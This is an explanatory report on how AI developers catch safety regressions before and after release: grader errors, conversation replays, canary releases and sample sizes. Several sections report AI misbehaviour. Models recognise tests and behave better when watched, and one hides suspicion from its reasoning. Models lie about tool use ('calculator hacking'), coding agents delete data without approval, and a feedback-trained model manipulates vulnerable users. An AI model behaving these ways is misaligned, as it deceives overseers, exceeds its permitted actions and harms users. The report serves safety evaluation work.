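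Grading mistakes that affect one version more than the other can create a false regression. The translation requests in GPT-5.5's hate test may be an example. If GPT-5.4 Thinking refused more of these requests, the grader's mistake would have lowered its score less. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company published the low score with a note instead of removing it. But it gave no corrected score for either model, so readers cannot tell whether a smaller regression would remain after correcting the mistake.

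GPT-5.2 Instant's pass rate against jailbreaks was 0.878, down from 0.976 for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and found that some of the errors were grader mistakes, while the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for help with illegal acts. It said it would look into these cases for future updates. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that the grader had wrongly failed some answers to images about self-harm, and concluded from a manual review that the model met the launch requirements.

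These investigations all began with a disappointing score. Checking only bad scores is understandable when time is limited, but it biases the results, because the team will correct errors that hurt the new version and leave those that help it. It is fairer to review a random sample of passes and failures from both versions, without telling reviewers which version wrote each answer.

The test setup can be faulty as well. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the original runs. A change of style can also affect a score. On the same benchmark, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and its score fell by 3.8 points, even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI attributed the drop to the shorter answers covering fewer of the details the graders look for. The score alone does not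 show whether Sol dropped padding or useful warnings. Sol's score rose slightly on another part of the benchmark, where its answers were similarly short.

### Long conversations and recognisable tests

Many tests grade only one answer. The developer gives the model a message, or the beginning of a stored conversation, and checks what it writes next. Some of OpenAI's hard tests use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, which OpenAI regards as close to a worst case. These tests show whether the candidate will continue the bad behavior, but not whether it would have started it.

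In a dynamic test, a second model plays a difficult user and reacts to the candidate's answers. The grader checks every answer, so a harmful reply counts even if the candidate later recovers. These tests can reveal regressions that tests of single answers miss. GPT-5.6 Sol's significant decline on self-harm appeared only in simulated conversations. On the standard self-harm test, OpenAI reported a score of 0.934, compared with 0.937 for the previous model, so a suite made up only of single-answer tests would have given no reason to investigate. The live experiments showed no increase in bad answers either. The simulated users may have been unrealistic, or the live experiments may have included too few dangerous conversations.

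A model can sometimes distinguish simulated users from real ones, and it may behave better when it recognises a test. If the new version recognises tests more often than the old one, it will score better in the comparison even if its behaviour with real users has not improved.

OpenAI's newer models recognise tests more often, at least in programming. OpenAI ran three models on simulated versions of its own staff's coding tasks and searched their written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. These appeared in 2.56% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.75% in the original tasks. GPT-6 Sol had about 36% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about 37% when OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three models had shown suspicion, so open suspicion does not explain the improvement.

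This check cannot detect a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes the method less reliable for newer models. The experiment also concerned coding rather than harmful content. Developers can partly address test recognition by replaying real conversations, which look less artificial than invented prompts and better show how often failures occur.

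### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic's 2025 system cards report how often each model responds harmlessly to requests that break its rules and how often it refuses harmless ones, alongside results for earlier Claude models. They include margins of error, so readers can judge whether a small difference between two models might be chance. Readers can't judge this from OpenAI's tables of hard prompts. But OpenAI's August table includes two updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, so readers can follow the same model from one month to the next.

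The changes in score on Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro make a regression easy to spot but hard to interpret without the starting score. A drop of 2.5 percentage points from 96.6% means 74% more failures, while the same drop from 60% means only 6% more.

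## Replaying real conversations through a candidate

Hard prompts can show that a new version is worse than the old one, but not how often users will receive a harmful answer. GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, failed 5.7% of OpenAI's hard prompts about hate, but a grader flagged only about 0.039% of its answers for hate in real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI now tries to forecast the real rate before release by having the candidate answer recent conversations that users had with the current version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deployment simulation and compares its forecasts with what happened after several releases.

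### The method step by step

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Remove account identifiers and other identifying details automatically.
3. Delete the old model's answer to the message and everything after it.
4. Have the candidate write a new answer.
5. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and write a grader for any that turn up.
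6. Grade every answer for every tracked behaviour. The share of flagged answers is the forecast.
7. After release, run the same graders on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

In an invented example, a candidate answers 500,000 conversations and the grader flags 60 answers for unsafe help with self-harm, so the forecast is 12 in 100,000. If the grader flags 30 of the current version's answers to the same conversations, the developer should expect the rate to double. After release, the grader flags 75 of 500,000 real answers, or 15 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues measure error by dividing the larger rate by the smaller, so this forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.25.

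The sample is random, so each subject appears in it about as often as in the conversations it was drawn from. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess which subjects an update will affect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven were kinds of harmful content and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts. It reports that the median error was 1.5 times and that the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

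The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as flagged answers per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
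| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its largest error, a factor of 21, was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This is dishonest but rarely dangerous, so the error for emotional reliance is more worrying. The forecast was slightly below the previous model's rate, but the real rate rose to 2.5 times that level. Of the eleven forecasts for harmful content, eight were too low and two were too high, so developers should be skeptical of a reassuring forecast.

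When the real rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for hard prompts. These cases cover only the kinds of harmful content for which OpenAI had hard prompts. Three of the six misses for hard prompts concerned extremism, where every version had a perfect score, so the test could not show a change. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and hard prompts in 16. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

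Among the large changes, the replay got the direction wrong only once, and that case was a real regression. Sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 answers when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1. Both the hard prompts and the researchers' later replay of that release pointed to a decrease.

A developer could also assume that the old rates will continue. The replay was closer to the truth than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error was no smaller. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9, where its errors were larger than the small real changes. The replay can still be useful, because a developer who assumes no change will never predict a regression.

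#### What "registered in advance" means here

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. On 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates, they replaced those forecasts with ones from an improved replay system. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made the replay look worse by comparison.

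For each set of forecasts, the table gives the *p*-value, which is the chance of an advantage at least this large if the replay were no better than the method it was compared with.

| Forecasts | Replay against hard prompts | Replay against old rates |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| April, before seeing the real rates | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.047 | 0.66 |

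The forecasts OpenAI had before the release did not clearly beat either rival. The final advantage over hard prompts has a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The improved system may well be better, but showing this would require testing it on another release without revising the forecasts afterward.

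### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay does not reproduce the live product faithfully, or because users' conversations change after the release. The researchers separated these by running a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations that users had already had with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

actual rate ÷ forecast = (actual rate ÷ second replay) × (second replay ÷ forecast)

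The first ratio compares the same model on the same kind of conversations, so it isolates the error from the reconstruction. The second compares two replays of the same model in the same set-up, so only the conversations differ. The two errors can cancel, so if a poor reconstruction halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will look accurate.

Poor reconstruction caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfect reconstruction, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replayed answers with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this mismatch, but some error remains. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 still gave a median error of a factor of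 1.5.

According to the same card, OpenAI's improvements to the system after the GPT-5.5 forecasts changed it too much for a fair comparison between those forecasts and the real rates, so OpenAI did not complete the method's last step for that release. It said it would prioritize such checks in future. Meanwhile, it compares a replay of the candidate with a replay of the current version. A fault in the reconstruction cancels out if it affects both versions equally, but it may not if one version uses a badly simulated tool more than the other.

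Users may change what they ask when a model gains a new tool, when the school year starts or when something happens in the news. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing system prompts during those weeks. The researchers had sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have worked better.

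A candidate's answers can also change how a conversation develops, but in a replay it writes only one answer, and all the earlier ones come from the old model. A candidate that slowly draws a user into dependence would have little chance to do so. In early experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But GPT-5.6 Sol's decline on self-harm appeared only in long simulated conversations.

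### Why rare harms stay invisible

Suppose a candidate gives a catastrophic answer in one conversation in ten million. The chance that a million replays contain no such answer is:

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ *e*^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

The developer would therefore see no cases nine times out of ten. It would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A service with a billion conversations a week would produce about 100 cases a week.

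OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Even for more common behaviours, comparing two versions takes a large sample. GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers about self-harm roughly 5 times in 100,000. By the formula for independent samples, a developer would need about 470,000 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. The study had about 200,000 conversations for each model before GPT-5.4.

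The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, but this rules out only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000. Even that figure depends on the automated search detecting any behaviour that appears at least ten times, and the evidence that it does is thin. When the researchers replayed the GPT-5.1 release, the search would have found calculator hacking, but this was a common behaviour and the only new one they know of from that period.

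Sampling risky conversations more heavily could help the method detect rarer harms. If 1% of conversations accounted for all cases of a harm, an overall rate of one in ten million would be one in 100,000 within that group. A million replays from the group would then contain about ten cases, and multiplying the measured rate by 0.01 would give the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling as future work. However, the developer must know where the harm will occur, which removes some of the advantage of a random sample, and the method still cannot reveal a danger that arises only from a feature the old model lacked. For such dangers, developers still need red teaming and other targeted tests.

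### Whether models take a replay for a test

Models rarely mistake replayed chats for tests. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replays as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each of six groups of conventional tests. Williams and colleagues also found signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replays and 26.8% of tests for scheming.

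The six groups, none of which tested harmful content, included maths competitions and programming tasks, which GPT-5.2 recognised mainly by their format. OpenAI notes that many of its conventional tests come from real conversations and do not have this problem, so replay probably has a much smaller advantage over OpenAI's hard prompts in this respect.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

A coding agent runs commands as well as writing text, so an untested candidate could do real damage on live systems. For the replay, OpenAI therefore uses a second language model to simulate the response to each command. This simulator gets the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. The researchers showed a judge model the real session and the replayed one. The judge picked the replay as the real session 49.5% of the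 time, where 50% is chance, up from 11.6% without the extra information. In the replays for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the figure was about 42%.

The replays for GPT-5.6 Sol pointed to a real problem, though with harmful actions rather than harmful content. They indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, would be more common with Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. It released Sol and advised users to supervise it on coding tasks. For Sol's successor, Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks and found 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for Sol.

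An earlier replay showed more misaligned actions from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4. In *GPT 5.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that a greater readiness to act might explain the result, but he still considered it "backsliding". OpenAI says in its post that the method has informed mitigations and deployment decisions, but does not name a release that it delayed or stopped because of a forecast.

### Privacy and the missing conversations

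For the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, its own employees' chats and API traffic. It published only overall rates and statistical comparisons. Automatically removing names and account details gives users some protection, but an unusual life story can still identify someone, and Williams and colleagues give no error rate for the removal.

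These exclusions protect privacy but may bias the forecasts. People who want to talk about suicide or abuse may choose a Temporary Chat because the subject is sensitive, and the replay would then contain too few of the conversations where a regression could do the most harm. The study also left out conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons, so the replay would miss a candidate's dangerous advice about an uploaded medical report.

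### Can outsiders do the same?

Independent researchers without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the resulting rates of unwanted behaviour with the real rates in ChatGPT. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

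Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to the real rate, but did much worse on the behaviours most closely tied to agents and tools. This is a useful result for such old data, though too weak to settle whether a particular update is safe. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. People who knew researchers would publish their chats may also have avoided the most personal subjects.

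Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without it, the average error for behaviours other than harmful content rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Sheahan and Carroll also ran the models with OpenAI's full safety systems, whereas an outsider using the API may not get the same instructions and filters as a ChatGPT user.

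Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with invented conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is striking because Petri is designed to find rare, serious misconduct, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may largely measure common faults, such as complying too readily or handling uncertainty badly.

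Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They could not check the other companies' results against real use, because those companies' conversations are private too. They have asked other developers to test public data against their own records.

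## Releasing to a few users first

Replaying old conversations shows how a candidate would have answered them, but not how people will react to its answers or what they will ask next. To find that out, a developer has to let people use the candidate. Most developers start with a small group of users and add more if nothing goes wrong.

### The stages and their rules

Employees usually get a change first. They can describe a fault precisely, and no customer is at risk. But they mostly use a chatbot for work, so they will find a broken feature sooner than bad advice to someone in crisis. This stage often has no numerical rule for passing, and the team moves the change to the next stage when satisfied with it.

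Opt-in testers are outsiders who have agreed to receive changes early. Microsoft invites a small set of customers into two "canary regions" of Azure, its cloud-computing service, where their systems run alongside some of Microsoft's own. Microsoft releases a change beyond these regions once tests and monitoring there show no problems. OpenAI's promised alpha phase for ChatGPT would also have relied on volunteers. Volunteers have consented to the risk, but they tend to be enthusiasts, who may use a chatbot differently from other users.

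Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation. The users who receive the change have not volunteered to test it. Suppose 5% of traffic goes to the candidate and the rest, the control group, stays on the current version. If the candidate fails 20% of its requests, those failures make up only 1% of all requests. That 1% might not stand out in the service's overall error rate, so the developer has to measure the two groups separately.

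A canary release is usually judged against the current version. Google's automated system, described in ACM Queue (2018), checks whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control group, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. A candidate can therefore pass because the current version is also bad. In April 2025, the version of ChatGPT already in use was sycophantic, so a canary that measured sycophancy against it would have understated how sycophantic the new version was.

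A canary catches only large faults. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary usually lasts from a few hours to a day and can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes, but the sample is too small for subtler effects. Measuring those takes an A/B test with larger groups. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), who describe LinkedIn's experiments in *SQR*, recommend moving to an even split as soon as the risk looks small. If a share *q* of the traffic gets the new version, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/[*q*(1 − *q*)], which is 4 at an even split and about 21 when *q* is 5%. The margin of error at 5% is therefore 2.3 times as wide. Xu, Duan and Huang also advise staying at the even split for at least a week, because a one-day test mostly measures heavy users.

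Between stages, the share of users grows in steps. LinkedIn's experiments took four steps on average, each lasting about six days. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) proposes a rule for choosing the size of the next step. Adapted to a harm that might increase, it is:

Pr(extra harm in the next step ≥ *C*, given the data so far) ≤ *R*

The developer chooses *C*, the most extra harm it would tolerate, and *R*, the acceptable chance of reaching it. In an invented example, the current version gave 10 harmful answers in 100,000 messages, and the candidate gave 12 in the same number. The best estimate is 2 extra harmful answers per 100,000 messages, but the true figure could plausibly be as high as 9.7. If *C* is 100 extra harmful answers and *R* is 5%, the next step can cover about a million messages.

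During a soak period, which Microsoft calls "bake time", a change stays at one stage of the rollout for a fixed time. Office workers log on in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a fault may appear only at certain hours. A soak period of a few hours could miss chatbot users who write in distress at night. Microsoft sets these periods by central policy so that the developers of a change can't shorten them, and makes exceptions only for emergencies such as a critical security fix. Under Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices*, a rollout should stop immediately after an alert about a problem that affects users, and continue only if every indicator stays normal for the whole soak period. The guidance also recommends checking usage figures, in case there is a problem that users haven't complained about.

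Some companies also keep a small group, perhaps 5% of users, on the old version for a month or more after the release. Xu and colleagues describe this as a way to learn whether an effect lasts. The group also serves as a control. OpenAI had no control group when it monitored its GPT-4o update over a weekend in April 2025, because every user had already received the update. Google warns against before-and-after comparisons of this kind, partly because people use a service differently at weekends.

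For ordinary software, these methods work fairly well. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report an estimate by the navigation app Waze that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. But the research behind canaries mostly concerns system performance and user engagement, as *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, and measuring these doesn't reveal harmful answers.

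### How many messages it takes to notice a harm

Suppose the current version gives a harmful answer to 1 message in 10,000 and the candidate to 2 in 10,000. The developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, each group needs this many messages:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

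The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is about 235,000 messages per group.

This assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the measured rates become about 11 and 12 in 10,000, and even with the worse version, ten of every twelve flags would be wrong. The difference between the rates is almost the same, but the false flags add so much random variation that each group needs about 1.8 million messages.

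| Rise in harmful answers | Messages per group, perfect grader | Messages per group, 1 false flag in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 5 in 10,000 | 29,000 | 128,000 |
| From 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 1.8 million |
| From 1 to 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 160 million |

The last row may be the most realistic for some of the worst harms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. If the model answers a tenth of these badly, the rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100,000. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

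Developers can reduce the false flags by finding the risky messages first and grading only the answers to them. To detect a doubling in the share of bad answers from 10% to 20%, a developer needs only about 200 risky messages in each group. Finding 200 still means searching about 2 million ordinary messages, but clinicians could then read every answer to the risky ones. The clinicians would not always agree. When OpenAI had clinicians rate answers in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

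A large service can collect this many messages quickly. If it receives 100 million messages a day and gives each group 1% of them, each group will have 235,000 in about six hours and 1.8 million in two days. A service with a million messages a day would need 24 days to reach the first number and six months to reach the second, so it would learn almost nothing about rare harms from a standard two-day canary.

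The formula also treats messages as independent, although one person's messages tend to resemble each other. If each person sends 20 messages and the correlation between one person's messages is 0.05, the required number of messages rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, from 235,000 to about 460,000.

Repeated checking also causes false alarms. A developer that tests for a difference ten times during a canary, each time with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will stop about 19% of harmless updates. Testing only once, at the end, avoids this but exposes users to a bad update for longer. Netflix uses sequential tests, which set a stricter standard for early results so that the total false-alarm rate stays fixed however often the software checks. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), this lets Netflix stop a bad canary automatically.

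### Why satisfaction can rise along with harm

Because harmful answers are hard to count, developers often rely on what users think of the candidate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling it back if errors increase or satisfaction falls. This is good advice for a prompt that breaks the format of an answer, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did well in its A/B test.

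Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested how well users' ratings track accuracy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and then challenged its correct answers to factual questions. Under this pressure, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the version with no special prompt 59.6%, and the version told to agree with users 8.7%. Then 398 people each used one version to discuss policy or improve an email. Users rated the version told to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and rated the version told to agree no differently from the one with no special prompt. The two tasks did not depend much on facts, so users may never have seen the inaccuracy. A live test would have the same weakness if most users never ask the kind of question that a candidate gets wrong.

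Flattery can also raise ratings while harming the user. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, although those answers worsened their judgement in personal conflicts. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research that found users are unlikely to notice sycophancy while it is happening.

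Real ratings show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to search Claude conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by agreeing with a user who believed they were being persecuted. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common severe kind, made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the model's advice and often regretted it. So ratings may reveal harms that users recognise, but not delusions they still hold. However, people choose whether to rate a conversation,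 and nobody knows how these users would have rated a better answer.

Some harms develop too slowly for a short test. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,364 people to different chatbots or to none for three weeks. People with a sycophantic chatbot consistently found their sessions more helpful than people with a neutral one did, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect is small, and the researchers had classed the measure as exploratory. A two-day A/B test would have recorded only the higher helpfulness. To detect the difference in satisfaction, a developer would have to hold back a control group for weeks and ask both groups about their lives outside the chat.

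A safeguard can also be useful without affecting user satisfaction. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that builds up over time, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. If a later update broke this feature, a preference test would probably miss it.

### Harms that an average hides

An average over all users can barely move even when a change greatly affects a few of them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and send 2% of the messages. The candidate raises their rate of harmful answers from 1 to 10 in 1,000 and leaves everyone else's at 1 in 1,000. The overall rate rises from 1 to 1.18 in 1,000, and detecting that would take about 530,000 messages per group. Comparing only the vulnerable users would take about 1,060 of their messages per group, or about 53,000 messages per group from all users.

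Training on user feedback can produce a model that behaves harmfully with only a few users, at least in a simulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated therapy clients. Most clients rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement of habits such as drug use. Even when those few made up only 2% of clients, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into the descriptions, so real users may be harder to identify, although deployed models also have much more information about their users than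 a short description.

A developer can set separate limits for separate risks, as in offline tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) provides early evidence for this approach. Doing this with live users raises a privacy problem, because the developer has to infer who is vulnerable from what they write. The developer also has to decide in advance which groups to look at.

A canary can also miss failures that appear only in long conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in these conversations. The model may correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. If a canary assigns each message at random to the old or new version, the new version will handle almost no long conversations by itself. Keeping each user on one version solves this, but the soak period must still last at least two weeks to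 catch a conversation that takes two weeks to go wrong.

### Anthropic's three changes in spring 2026

The best public account of how gradual harm can go unrecognised is about quality rather than safety. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The model's weights had not changed, and other companies' software using Claude through the API was unaffected.

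| Change | Live | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Weaker answers |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper to resume | Forgetful, repetitive work |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | 3% drop on one evaluation |

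Anthropic deliberately lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared to have frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that the tool felt less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high. It had known from its tests that the medium setting was less intelligent, but had misjudged how much users would mind.

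The second change contained a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the record of a session, so the reasons for its earlier steps are available at each new one. A temporary store called a cache allows this record to be reused with little computation, but its contents expire when a session is idle. Anthropic therefore decided to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, to leave less text to reprocess. The code instead deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its actions. Each deletion also made the cached text useless, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

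This bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests of individual functions, end-to-end tests of the whole tool, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a test suite that starts a fresh session for every test would never trigger it. Anthropic called this a corner case, but Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read the report, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

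The third change was the prompt line that limited final answers to 100 words and the text between Claude's actions to 25 words. Anthropic tested it for several weeks without finding a loss, then released it with a new model, Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed the 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6.

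#### What hid the causes

The first two changes overlapped for 12 days. When Anthropic reversed the first change, the caching bug was still causing similar complaints, and the length limits arrived six days after that bug was fixed. Each change also affected different users. Anthropic saw what looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which it could not at first distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Google advises running only one canary at a time for this reason. A developer can still separate the causes when changes overlap if it records which changes each user has received and keeps a control group for each change.

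Staff use was a weak check because many employees ran a version for testing new features, not the public one. Two unrelated experiments then made the caching bug hard to reproduce. One ran on Anthropic's servers and affected only its staff. The other changed how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week.

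Outsiders found useful evidence in their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which showed that Claude was doing less research before editing code. The findings fit Anthropic's account of the causes but do not prove each one. Programmers can compare old and new work in this way and send the developer an example that reproduces the fault, but people harmed by a chatbot's flattery are unlikely to do so.

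#### What the new controls would have caught

Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues to test the effect of individual lines. These tests would probably have caught the problem with the length limits, since Anthropic found the drop this way. Anthropic also told its engineers to apply model-specific changes only to the model concerned. That would have spared users of the older models from the limits, which were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy.

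If more employees had used the exact public version, they would have had a better chance of encountering the caching bug, though the display change would still have hidden it from many of them. Better code review might also have caught the bug. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty changes and all the related code, the reviewer found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. But Anthropic already knew which changes to examine, and it released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug shipped.

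Anthropic also promised soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that could reduce intelligence. These measures would have been most useful for the cut in reasoning effort, because complaints from a small group could have shown how much users valued the lost quality before the change reached everyone. They would also have suited the caching bug, since comparing resumed sessions between users with and without the new version might have shown that it used up people's limits faster. But Anthropic had regarded the change that caused the bug as an efficiency improvement, so the new rule would have applied only if someone had recognised that deleting reasoning could make Claude less intelligent.

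### Is it right to test on users?

A canary release tests software that may be unsafe on people who have not agreed to test it. Naveed and Fain needed a research ethics board's approval and participants' signed consent for a study in which people discussed plastic bags with a flattering chatbot. A developer can release a similar chatbot to a million people overnight, including some who are suicidal, without telling them.

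The usual defense of releasing to a few users first is that a full release would expose many more people. With a perfect grader, detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes 235,000 messages to the candidate. The candidate would answer about 47 of them harmfully, compared with about 24 for the current version. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a full release would cause 10,000 extra harmful answers every day. No offline test is good enough to remove all risk for the first users.

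This reply is convincing only if the canary can detect the harm. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about lost revenue. Giving a harmful change to 10% of users for two weeks does more damage than giving it to 50% for two days, and the smaller test may still find nothing. A canary that measures only crashes and user satisfaction exposes people to a risk of harmful advice with no chance of detecting it.

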